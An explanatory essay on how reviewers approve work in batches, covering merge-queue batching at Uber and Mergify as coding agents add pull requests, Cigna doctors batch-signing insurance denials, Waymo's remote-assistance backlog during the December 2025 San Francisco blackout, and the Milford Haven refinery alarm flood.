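Batching is faster because the queue tests a whole group of changes in one build, which means assembling the program and running its checks. If the build passes, the queue merges the group, and if it fails, the queue splits the group and tries again. When Ananthanarayanan and colleagues wrote, Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, instead rejected the whole batch after any failure in its four-hour test run, and engineers called sheriffs had to find the change responsible by hand.

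Large batches fail often because one faulty change fails the whole batch. If 5% of changes are faulty, a batch of 20 fails 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). GitHub (2024) reports that it can deploy 30 or more of its own changes at once, up from 15 under its previous system. At a 5% fault rate, a batch of 30 would fail 79% of the time, so batches that large only make sense if most faults are removed before the changes reach the queue.

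The best batch size follows from a method that Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 for finding syphilis among army recruits. A laboratory mixes blood from k people and tests the mixture. If it is clean, one test has cleared everyone. If it isn't, the laboratory tests each person separately. When each person is infected with probability p, the expected number of tests per person is

1/k + 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

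The 1/k term is each person's share of the group test, and the rest is the chance that the group fails and the person needs a separate test. The table applies the formula to code changes.

| Batch size | Batches that fail (1% faulty) | Tests per change (1% faulty) | Batches that fail (5% faulty) | Tests per change (5% faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 23% | 0.43 |
| 11 | 10% | 0.20 | 43% | 0.52 |
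| 20 | 18% | 0.23 | 64% | 0.69 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.41 | 92% | 0.94 |

When 1% of changes are faulty, batches of 11 work best and save about 80% of the tests. At 5%, the best batch size is 5, and the saving falls to 57%. Once about 31% of changes are faulty, no batch size saves any tests.

### Why the arithmetic fails for interactions and for people

Dorfman's formula assumes that each item is faulty or sound independently of the others, and that a group fails exactly when it contains a faulty item. It also assumes that testing a group takes the same effort as testing one item and is just as accurate.

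Interactions between changes violate the first of these assumptions. Suppose 16 changes are waiting, and change 3 adds a price cache while change 12 adds a bulk update that ignores it. The batch fails. Dorfman's next step is to test each change alone, and all 16 pass. Testing each half of the batch separately doesn't help either, because changes 3 and 12 are in different halves.

The queue can find the problem if it instead tests groups that all start at change 1. Changes 1 to 8 pass, 1 to 12 fail, and 1 to 10 and then 1 to 11 pass, so adding change 12 must cause the failure. The queue then tests the other 15 together and merges them. Counting the original batch, that takes six builds instead of 16. But the queue rejects change 12 only because it arrived later. Someone who understood both changes might have preferred to keep it and drop the cache, or to add the missing line.

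Interactions can also hide a broken change. If change 5 breaks something and change 9 repairs it, the batch passes, although the program doesn't work with change 5 alone. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues point out that Chromium's method therefore produced batches that were safe to release, though the individual changes in them were not necessarily safe. An engineer who later needs to go back to an earlier version may get a broken one.

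The assumptions about effort and accuracy fail when the tester is a person. She still has to read all 20 requests in a batch of 20, so batching doesn't give her the 1/k saving. She may also read the last request less carefully than the first, and the method does not retest a group that has passed. Signing a batch, as doctors have done with insurance denials, saves a person time only if she reads less of each item.

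### Testing the likely outcomes in advance

SubmitQueue tests several combinations at the same time, before it knows which results it will need. Suppose changes A, B and C arrive in that order. A needs one build. B needs two, one on top of A in case A passes and one without A in case A fails. C needs four, because A and B can each be merged or rejected. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 builds. In general, n changes need 2ⁿ − 1 builds, so ten changes need 1,023.

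Nearly all of those builds are wasted. Once A passes, for example, every build without A is useless. The queue uses exactly one result for each change, so it needs only n of the 2ⁿ − 1 builds, but which n isn't known in advance.

SubmitQueue therefore uses a statistical model, trained on past changes, to estimate how likely each change is to pass and how likely each pair is to conflict. The model's inputs include the number of files edited, the developer's name, and whether earlier builds containing the change succeeded. The queue then runs the builds whose results it is most likely to need.

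In the next table, each change has a 90% chance of passing alone, and A and B have a 5% chance of conflicting. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Uber's method.

| Build | When the queue needs it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always | 100% |
| A + B | A passes | 90% |
| B | A fails | 10% |
| A + B + C | A passes, and so does B on top of it | 76.5% |
| A + C | A passes, but B fails on top of it | 13.5% |
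| B + C | A fails and B passes | 9% |
| C | A and B both fail | 1% |

The probabilities add up to three because the queue will use three results. If it runs only A, A + B and A + B + C, it can decide on all three changes 76.5% of the time. When a prediction is wrong, the queue stops the builds it no longer needs and starts others.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues tested this by replaying nine months of real iPhone app changes at fixed rates. They compared each method with an imaginary queue that knew every outcome beforehand. The table shows how many times longer changes took with each method than with that queue, at 500 changes an hour. The first three rows assume 500 test machines.

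| Method | Typical change (median) | Slow change (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| SubmitQueue | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Assume every earlier change will pass | 8.77 | 10.06 |
| Treat every outcome as equally likely | 9.04 | 10.91 |
| One at a time, except for independent changes | 80 | 129 |

Extra machines helped little when the queue treated every outcome as equally likely. Going from 100 machines to 500 reduced its median from 11.2 to 9.0 times the perfect queue's. There are so many possible combinations that a few hundred more machines make little difference unless the queue can predict which combinations are worth testing.

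### Finding out which changes are independent

Uber uses predictions to choose which combinations to test, and a conflict graph to reduce how many there are. A line between two changes in Uber's graph means only that they might clash and need testing together. Most such pairs don't clash, as the 5% figure shows.

If A might conflict with both B and C, but B and C are independent, the number of possible builds falls from seven to five. The savings are much larger when changes form separate clusters, because the queue can test each cluster by itself.

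Uber can draw this graph automatically because its build system divides the code into parts called targets and records what each one depends on. A change affects every target whose files it edits, and every target that depends on those. If two changes affect the same target, SubmitQueue draws a line between them.

Comparing the two lists of targets can miss a clash. Suppose one change edits the code that calculates fares, and another makes the receipts page use that code for the first time. The first affects fares and the second affects receipts, so the lists don't overlap. But with both changes in place, receipts depend on the edited fare code. SubmitQueue catches this by also comparing how the changes alter the dependencies. Over five months, only 7.9% of changes to the iPhone code altered any dependencies, so SubmitQueue can skip this slower comparison for most changes.

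The graph helps less when every part of the code depends on every other part. Uber's iPhone code is close to that, so many changes might clash, but the graph still cut the perfect queue's 95th-percentile time by up to 60%.

Uber has largely automated the search for changes that affect each other, but only because its engineers had already declared the dependencies. Most agents outside software have no such record of dependencies. According to *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025), a company copying the approach might have to overhaul its whole testing infrastructure.

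Uber's method also depends on being able to discard failed combinations. The queue can try A + B safely because a build runs on a test machine and leaves the official version unchanged. The street-party organiser can't test the invitations by sending them, because they can't be unsent.

### Fewer wasted builds

By 2024, SubmitQueue served more than four thousand engineers and handled tens of thousands of changes a month, but it wasted a lot of computing. It stopped between 40% and 65% of builds before they finished, because newer ones looked more useful, and often had to start replacements later. Small changes also had to wait behind large ones that took much longer to test.

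*CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber improved the queue. The queue now predicts how long each build will take as well as whether it will pass. A small change can overtake a large one if its tests give the same result with and without the large change, because the order then doesn't matter. The queue also skips any build whose result it is unlikely to need.

Uber introduced the new version in July 2024 for its three largest collections of code. For each wait in the table, 95% of changes waited that long or less.

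| Code | Builds per change, before | Builds per change, after | Wait before (minutes) | Wait after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (server software) | 3.39 | 1.85 | 33.7 | 18.6 |
| iPhone | 4.93 | 2.57 | 14.9 | 9.9 |
| Android | 5.43 | 1.96 | 25.4 | 17.3 |

Across the three, the queue ran about 53% fewer builds per change, used 44% less processor time and shortened these waits by 37%. Uber compared the weeks before and after the switch without a control group, so a change in workload may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the queue now needs only two or three builds per change, though the number of possible builds grows exponentially.

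### Queues full of code written by agents

The conflict rates of 5% and 40% date from when people wrote nearly all of Uber's code. By August 2026, agents had a part in more than 70% of its pull requests, according to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026). Judging by the 2019 data, a larger share of changes will probably conflict if more are pending at once, unless agents' changes are cleaner or overlap less in the parts they touch.

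There is some evidence that AI-assisted changes cause fewer breakages. *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones* (Danjou, 2026) analysed 153,000 merges by 160 teams over 90 days. Changes written with AI assistance broke the official version 1.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the rest. Danjou runs Mergify, which sells merge queues, and the data come from its customers. The breakage rate also varied 16-fold with team size, so if small teams use AI more, that alone could produce such a gap. A team that halves the risk of each change but merges three times as many will still have more breakages overall.

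GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits, or saved sets of edits, in September 2026, more than five times the previous year's total (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*). Anthropic had to redesign its merge queue because the extra pull requests "completely blew out the expectations of it", according to Mike Krieger, its product chief at the time, quoted by the software-tools company Trunk.

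The developer Mitchell Hashimoto has argued that merge queues fail when a swarm of agents uses them. Danjou, in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, calls him half right and says the queue isn't the part that fails. Mergify's own queue normally tests every change separately. When agents submit changes faster than it can test them, it now switches to larger batches until submissions slow down. Mergify acknowledges in the title of *How we made our merge queue lower its own quality bar* that this lowers its standard, since a passing batch shows that the whole group works but not that each change in it does.

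Uber instead tries to limit what reaches the queue. In *Agentic SDLC at Uber*, Medisetty and Huda (2026) describe a coding agent that stops at a draft instead of immediately sending it for shared testing. It first runs the app in a simulator, compares a screenshot with the design, and tests the new feature with the servers it depends on. Agents can do routine maintenance on Sundays, when test machines are free, with a cap on how many of the resulting changes engineers face on Monday.

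Human review at Uber is now slower than the merge queue. *Building uReview* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026) reports that engineers waited three hours for a first review in 2024 and nine hours in 2026. After the 2024 improvements to the merge queue, 95% of changes waited there less than 20 minutes. People still approved the code when Bond and Ketkar spoke, but the two expected Uber to let machines approve some changes soon. The queue would then test combinations of changes that no person had read, even individually.

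### What a passing build leaves open

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that Uber's official versions have passed every check since SubmitQueue's launch. Such checks could have prevented the slow app, depending on what they measured. Suppose 200 changes each add five milliseconds to the app's opening time, for a total of one second. A test that lets each change add at most ten milliseconds would pass all of them, while a test that limits total opening time to two seconds would stop the change that exceeded it. The queue can enforce either rule, but someone has to think of limiting the total.

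Agents don't reliably write tests that would catch such problems. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines performance fixes that coding agents wrote and projects accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked and wouldn't fail if a later change undid it.

Xiong and colleagues note that a queue that relies on tests and takes changes one at a time may reject two that are valid only together, such as a new lookup function and the code that calls it. It can also merge a combination that passes every visible test but fails a safety check nobody gave the queue.

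Some combinations of changes work as intended and are still a mistake. Suppose one agent adds a 30% discount for new riders, and another adds 40% off trips from a stadium after a match. Both discounts pass their tests, alone and together, unless someone has specified a maximum discount. With both discounts, a new rider leaving the stadium gets 70% off. Whether Uber wants that is a business decision, and a reviewer who approves the two changes on different days may never realise that she has made it.

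## Insurance denials signed in batches by Cigna doctors

Doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, signed refusals to pay for medical tests and treatments in batches that software had prepared. They had no equivalent of the single test run that lets Uber's merge queue approve a whole batch of changes. Cigna's software matched codes on each claim to a list of rules and was not an AI agent, so the case is evidence about how people approve many decisions at once, not about how agents behave.

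A claim here is a request for payment for care a patient has already received. The doctors were approving proposed denials, so the harmful items in a batch were denials of claims that Cigna should have paid.

### How a claim ended up in a batch

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation with The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. It describes PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier.

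Cigna kept a list of procedures and the diagnoses that justified each one. Its software paid claims whose codes matched the list and sent the rest to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The director then rejected a whole group of claims with an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

Former employees said the directors saw no patient records. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit summarise their case, Cigna says the directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The accounts differ on how much the directors considered, but Cigna's list doesn't include the patient's medical record either.

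The system made it cheap to refuse small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim.

One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor agreed, because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* argues that this case was a poor example, though its writer has little doubt that insurers refuse some claims they should pay.

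### What an average of 1.2 seconds can show

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

ProPublica took the 1.2-second average from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) explain in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that the spreadsheets listed a "handle time" for each type of case. Cigna said this was the average time its directors took to decide a case, while former directors said it was the most time they were supposed to spend. The 1.2 seconds was probably the handle time for PxDx claims, but ProPublica hasn't confirmed this. Cigna says in the joint report that the figure is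 inaccurate. It also told the reporters that their copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, but didn't say what was wrong with it.

If the average of 1.2 seconds per claim is correct and a proper check takes at least a minute, no more than 2% of the claims can have had one. The average wouldn't prove that the doctors ignored every claim. At that rate a batch of 50 takes a minute, and a doctor could click through 49 claims in ten seconds and spend the other 50 seconds on one that looked odd. For requests to approve treatment in advance, the handle time was four minutes, 200 times the 1.2-second average.

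The average also can't show how many refusals were wrong, or whether directors became less attentive late in a session, as Claude Code's testers did. A better measure would be the share of flagged claims that directors decided to pay after all. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna gives that number, so this case has no catch rate to compare with the others.

Directors may have had a reason to hurry. Rucker and Armstrong reproduced 87% of the doctors' productivity scores by multiplying the number of cases by their handle times and dividing by the hours worked. If PxDx claims counted the same way, a director who spent a full minute on one would get credit for 1.2 seconds. Cigna denies that it ties pay to handle times, but in 2019 the boss of Debby Day, a former director, wrote to her that the number of cases she handled was a factor in raises and bonuses. Day said she had asked how often appeals overturned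 directors' decisions, and nobody would tell her. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) responded in July that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In an undated statement on its website, Cigna says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna adds that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Patients have already been treated by then, and clinics in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for the refused amount. A clinic can appeal, or correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim.

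Cigna adds that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refuses claims with unsuitable codes in a similar way. ProPublica had reported that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna also says savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and that its directors have no incentive to deny claims. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) argues that PxDx only checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment.

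Several of these points are strong. Refusing to pay for a vitamin D test does much less harm than refusing to pay for surgery, and a clinic can easily fix a mistyped code. But the 94% shows only that the list lets most claims through. If that share held in early 2022, 300,000 denials would mean the software had checked about five million claims. The question is whether the doctors looked properly at the 6% the software picked out.

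### The lawsuit and the official inquiries

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

The patients' plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors signed the denials. The judge disagreed because, in his view, the plain language of the plan didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let the patients pursue a claim under a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He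 wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that three of the six patients couldn't challenge PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that PxDx never handled their claims and those patients had provided no evidence that it did.

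In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides say they have mostly finished exchanging documents, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

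In May 2023, ProPublica reported that a House of Representatives committee had asked Cigna for documents, including any memos on whether PxDx was legal, and that two organisations that accredit health insurers had opened investigations. According to Rucker and Armstrong, the US Labor Department was still examining such practices in April 2024.

### Whether a batch signature counts as individual review

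California has since passed SB 1120, a law aimed at software in these decisions, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains that the software must use the patient's own clinical information and can't deny, delay or change care by itself. A physician or another competent professional must make the final decision. According to the law firm Proskauer, this person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable" and the individual circumstances. Proskauer adds that federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, also requires a professional to review such decisions.

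In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. The label may matter little under the new law, because the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* applies its standards to decision support tools in general.

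These duties concern what the doctor considers, not how many claims she signs at once. She would seem to comply if she read 50 patients' records and then signed once, but probably not if she signed 50 refusals after seeing only the codes. An insurer could still argue that a patient's history isn't "applicable" to a cheap test. The Cigna ruling doesn't settle this, because it relied on the older California law and concerned denials from before 2025.

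### What the doctors were approving

Batching saved effort by treating claims with the same kind of mismatch as the same case. Suppose a batch contains these three claims for vitamin D tests.

| What the doctor sees | What the patient's file shows | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis not on the list | A routine check-up with no symptoms | Refuse payment |
| Diagnosis not on the list | A listed condition, but the clinic entered the wrong code | Correct the code and pay |
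| Diagnosis not on the list | Bone pain that a deficiency could explain | A doctor should judge whether the test was reasonable |

The doctor could not tell the claims apart from the first column, even after studying it for an hour. More time would have helped Cigna's directors only if they had also had the files.

Cigna officials had made a real decision about these claims much earlier. In 2014, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. According to an estimate in an internal presentation, Cigna would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The officials who weighed that change could see its combined effect, unlike a director looking at 50 mismatched codes.

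The later signatures made it look as though a doctor had decided each case. Van Terheyden's letter carried a director's signature, and it would have looked the same if she had studied his file for ten minutes. An auditor could tell the difference if the record listed which files the doctor had opened and which claims she had removed from the batch. If someone approves 50 agents' requests because a filter has marked them as routine, the log will likewise show 50 human approvals, even though she relied on the filter.

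### When one decision can reasonably cover many cases

An insurer could approve the rule openly. A named doctor would decide which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test and take responsibility for that list, and the insurer would tell the patient by letter that it had refused the claim under a rule. Cigna already publishes its coverage policies, and it pays matching claims without a doctor's signature. That seems reasonable, because a wrong payment costs little and nobody pretends that a doctor reviewed it. Refusing claims by rule would be just as open, but in California it would probably break the law.

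Before anyone signs, the insurer's software could also set aside possible exceptions for a doctor to read individually, such as claims with a note from the clinic or claims for procedures where appeals often succeed. This works only for exceptions that leave some trace in the claim, so someone also has to check the claims that look ordinary.

A random sample can do that. Suppose a doctor draws 59 refusals at random from a large batch, reads each patient's file and finds every refusal correct. If 5% of the batch were wrong, each draw would have a 95% chance of being correct, and the chance of getting 59 correct ones in a row would be

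0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

or just under 5%. A higher error rate would make this even less likely. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the refusals are wrong. A sample of 58 would fall just short, because the chance would be 5.1%.

The next table gives the sample needed for stricter limits, again assuming that the doctor finds no errors. The hours are based on four minutes a file, Cigna's handle time for advance approvals.

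| Error rate is below | Files to check | Hours of reading | Wrong refusals that could remain among 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 | Almost 15,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 20 | Almost 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 200 | Almost 300 |

Reading all 300,000 files would take 20,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 60 doctors. Sampling takes far less time, but the 5% limit in the first row still allows many wrong refusals. One mistake among the 59 sampled files would raise that limit to about 8%.

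Errors can also be concentrated in one part of the batch. If 2% of the claims were for nerve tests and every denial of those claims was wrong, a sample of 59 would have a 30% chance of including none of them. Sampling each procedure separately would be safer.

Appeals can't replace a random sample, because patients choose whether to appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. A sample also can't replace individual review where the law requires it. The insurer can use a sample to estimate how many denials in the batch are wrong, but that doesn't help a patient whose claim wasn't in the sample.

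Sampling suits insurance claims because refusing one patient's test rarely affects whether another patient's claim is sound, but it doesn't measure how items interact. If a batch of 1,000 agent requests contains one conflicting pair, a random sample of 59 has only about a 0.3% chance of including both requests, and the reviewer would still have to think of comparing them.

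## Waymo's remote assistance during the San Francisco blackout

Driverless cars take up road space while they wait for an answer, whereas insurance claims can wait without getting in each other's way. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs staff to answer questions from its cars. On the evening of 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, the cars sent more questions than the staff could answer promptly.

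### How a car asks for advice

Waymo's driving software always controls the steering, brakes and speed. When a situation is ambiguous, the car sends a request to Remote Assistance, a pool of people who serve the whole fleet. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes the system in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). Each request goes to an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of question. The assistant usually answers within seconds and returns to the pool, and their next request may come from a different car.

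Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean. Others are requests for a path around an obstacle. The assistant can suggest a path but can't steer, and the software can delay or reject the suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before it took the route an assistant had proposed. A specialist team in the United States handles crashes, police and towing. That team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used this ability outside training.

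The assistants don't watch particular cars, and according to McNamara the software settles the vast majority of its questions before a person replies. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Unlike most of the software's questions, this is a full approval request, because the car waits in the road until the assistant answers.

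### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars. The assistants only answer questions, so this ratio doesn't measure fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise well. The cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, so there are about 1.8 minutes of assistants' time per ride. That could be plenty if a typical ride needs a few seconds of help.

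Waymo published these figures two months after the blackout, so the number of staff on duty that evening may have been different. It plans staffing from past rates of help requests in each city and at each time of day, and from the trips it expects. This works well as long as an evening's requests resemble those on earlier evenings.

### The evening of 20 December

Waymo (2026) described the blackout in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The blackout affected nearly a third of San Francisco.

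| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have little trouble with them |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests rise far above the usual level, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park the cars or bring them back |
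| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

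The 1,593 figure is the number of stops, and each car stopped about twice on average. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is nearly twice as many as were in the area.

Waymo says the count overstates its effect on traffic. It includes cars that had stopped because of congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle in front of them, and nobody has checked whether each car needed help. But the count also leaves out every stop of less than two minutes, and it does not distinguish a two-minute stop from a forty-minute one. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away is included in the 96%. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

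SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. It counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the remaining 4% of stops in Waymo's filing.

City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that the mayor had to contact Waymo's executives himself, according to The Voice of San Francisco. She also said that responders moved many of the cars but that Waymo knew of only two. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, conceded, "We did not perform well," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

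The hotline could have been a backup for the overloaded assistants, but the blackout overloaded it too. A backup is much less useful if the same event can overload both it and the primary system.

### When one cause produces many requests

The following example shows how a staffing level that looks generous can fail. Apart from the 70 assistants, all the numbers are invented.

Suppose each assistant can answer two requests a minute, so the pool of 70 can handle 140. On a normal day, an average of 100 requests arrive each minute. If the cars ask independently of each other, the number per minute follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. That is √100 = 10, so between 80 and 120 requests arrive in most minutes. More than 140 arrive in only about one minute every 11 days, and the assistants soon catch up. A manager who looked at months of these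 records would reasonably conclude that 70 people were enough.

Then the power fails, and many cars reach dark traffic signals at the same time. If 200 requests arrive each minute, the line grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the line waits 600 / 140 = 4.3 minutes. The next table covers the case where requests then fall back to 100 a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
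|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 26 seconds |
| 5 | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 10 (surge ends) | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |
| 15 | 400 | 2 minutes 51 seconds |
| 20 | 200 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 25 | 0 | None |

Ten minutes of overload cause 25 minutes of delays, because the assistants can reduce the backlog by only 40 requests a minute after the surge ends. If the pool answers requests in order of arrival, a car in another city with power waits as long as one in San Francisco.

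A real line would grow more slowly as it got longer, because a car that is already waiting reaches no new junctions that would prompt a request. But stationary cars cause congestion, which may lead other cars to send more requests.

A larger fleet can be more vulnerable to a surge with a shared cause. With 10,000 requests a minute, the standard deviation is 100, so 4% spare capacity protects against random variation about as well as 40% did in the smaller fleet. If the company let its margin shrink to 4% as it grew and a shared cause then doubled the requests, 96,000 would be waiting after ten minutes. A new request would wait over nine minutes, compared with four in the smaller fleet.

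AI agents could easily produce the same pattern. If a hundred agents use one payment service and its password expires, they may all ask for help within a minute, although each normally asks once a week. A single reviewer would suddenly have more to read than they could manage, and nobody could have predicted the surge from the average rate of requests.

### Why the order of the answers mattered

More assistants would have shortened the queue for help, but the robotaxis also blocked each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points to images of this. Clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars before others, which Smith thinks is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

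Ten Waymo cars might be waiting for advice in one lane, with the front car at a dark signal. If the front car's request is last in the queue of requests, no car can move until the other nine have been answered. If an assistant answers the front car first, the others may be able to follow it without help. Four cars around a block can also each be in the way of the next, so that telling any of them to go ahead achieves nothing until one backs up or takes another route.

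The assistants need a map that shows which car is blocking which, because an assistant who sees one car's question at a time can answer it correctly and still leave the street jammed. A conflict graph would not reveal this problem, since the ten requests are compatible and an assistant can approve all of them.

Smith called his explanation speculation. He also considered that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's later account of a backlog supports his suspicion that requests had exceeded capacity, but it doesn't cover how Waymo prioritized them. Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a triage system to decide which operational problems to handle first.

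The harm from a slow response also depends on what the machine does while it waits. A coding agent usually leaves the files as they were, so a slow reviewer delays the work but does little damage, whereas a car at a junction does harm by standing still. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that an unanswered request not affect a truck's safety. The truck would do something safe by itself, such as pull off the freeway. That is harder on a crowded city street, but a dark junction is a particularly bad place to wait.

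### One judgement about a whole region

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. By the end of January 2026, it had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so it can respond sooner. It had also added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

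In the worked example, if marking the region prevented the 100 extra requests a minute, the line would start to shrink immediately. The person who marks the region can also use better evidence, such as reports from the power company, than an assistant looking through one car's cameras.

But a mistake about the region affects every car in it. Power may return to some streets before others, and police officers may be directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, as they were that night. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026, partly because they had trouble at intersections where people were directing traffic. A rule for a whole region needs exceptions, and a car that detects a person in the middle of a junction should probably still request remote assistance.

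Reviewers of AI agents could use a similar method. When the payment password expires, the approval system could combine the hundred requests into one question, such as whether every agent should pause until someone renews the password. But requests that look alike may have different causes, like the claims that Cigna's doctors signed in batches. For example, one of the hundred agents may have failed because someone had blocked a fraudulent payment.

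A company can also limit demand before a queue forms. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its remote staff are and, according to its own letter to Markey, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre if necessary. Someone with many AI agents could likewise pause the least urgent ones when the queue reaches a set length. Pausing early helps. At the March hearing, Cooper explained that Waymo hadn't paused its service immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

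### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Operators in industrial control rooms had faced this problem three decades earlier. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid built up behind a closed valve that the control system showed as open. About five hours after the storm, escaping hydrocarbons exploded and injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

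Many effects of the same disturbance set off alarms. The system gave most of the alarms high priority, and the operators had no overview that clearly showed liquid entering part of the plant faster than it was leaving. Answering each alarm separately was a poor way to find the closed valve.

In 1999, EEMUA, an association of engineering companies, published guidance on alarm systems. It recommends that each operator receive an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The flood of alarms at Milford Haven was more than 12 times the limit after an upset, even when divided between two people. The guidance also recommends that designers suppress or group alarms that follow predictably from one event, which is similar to marking a blackout region.

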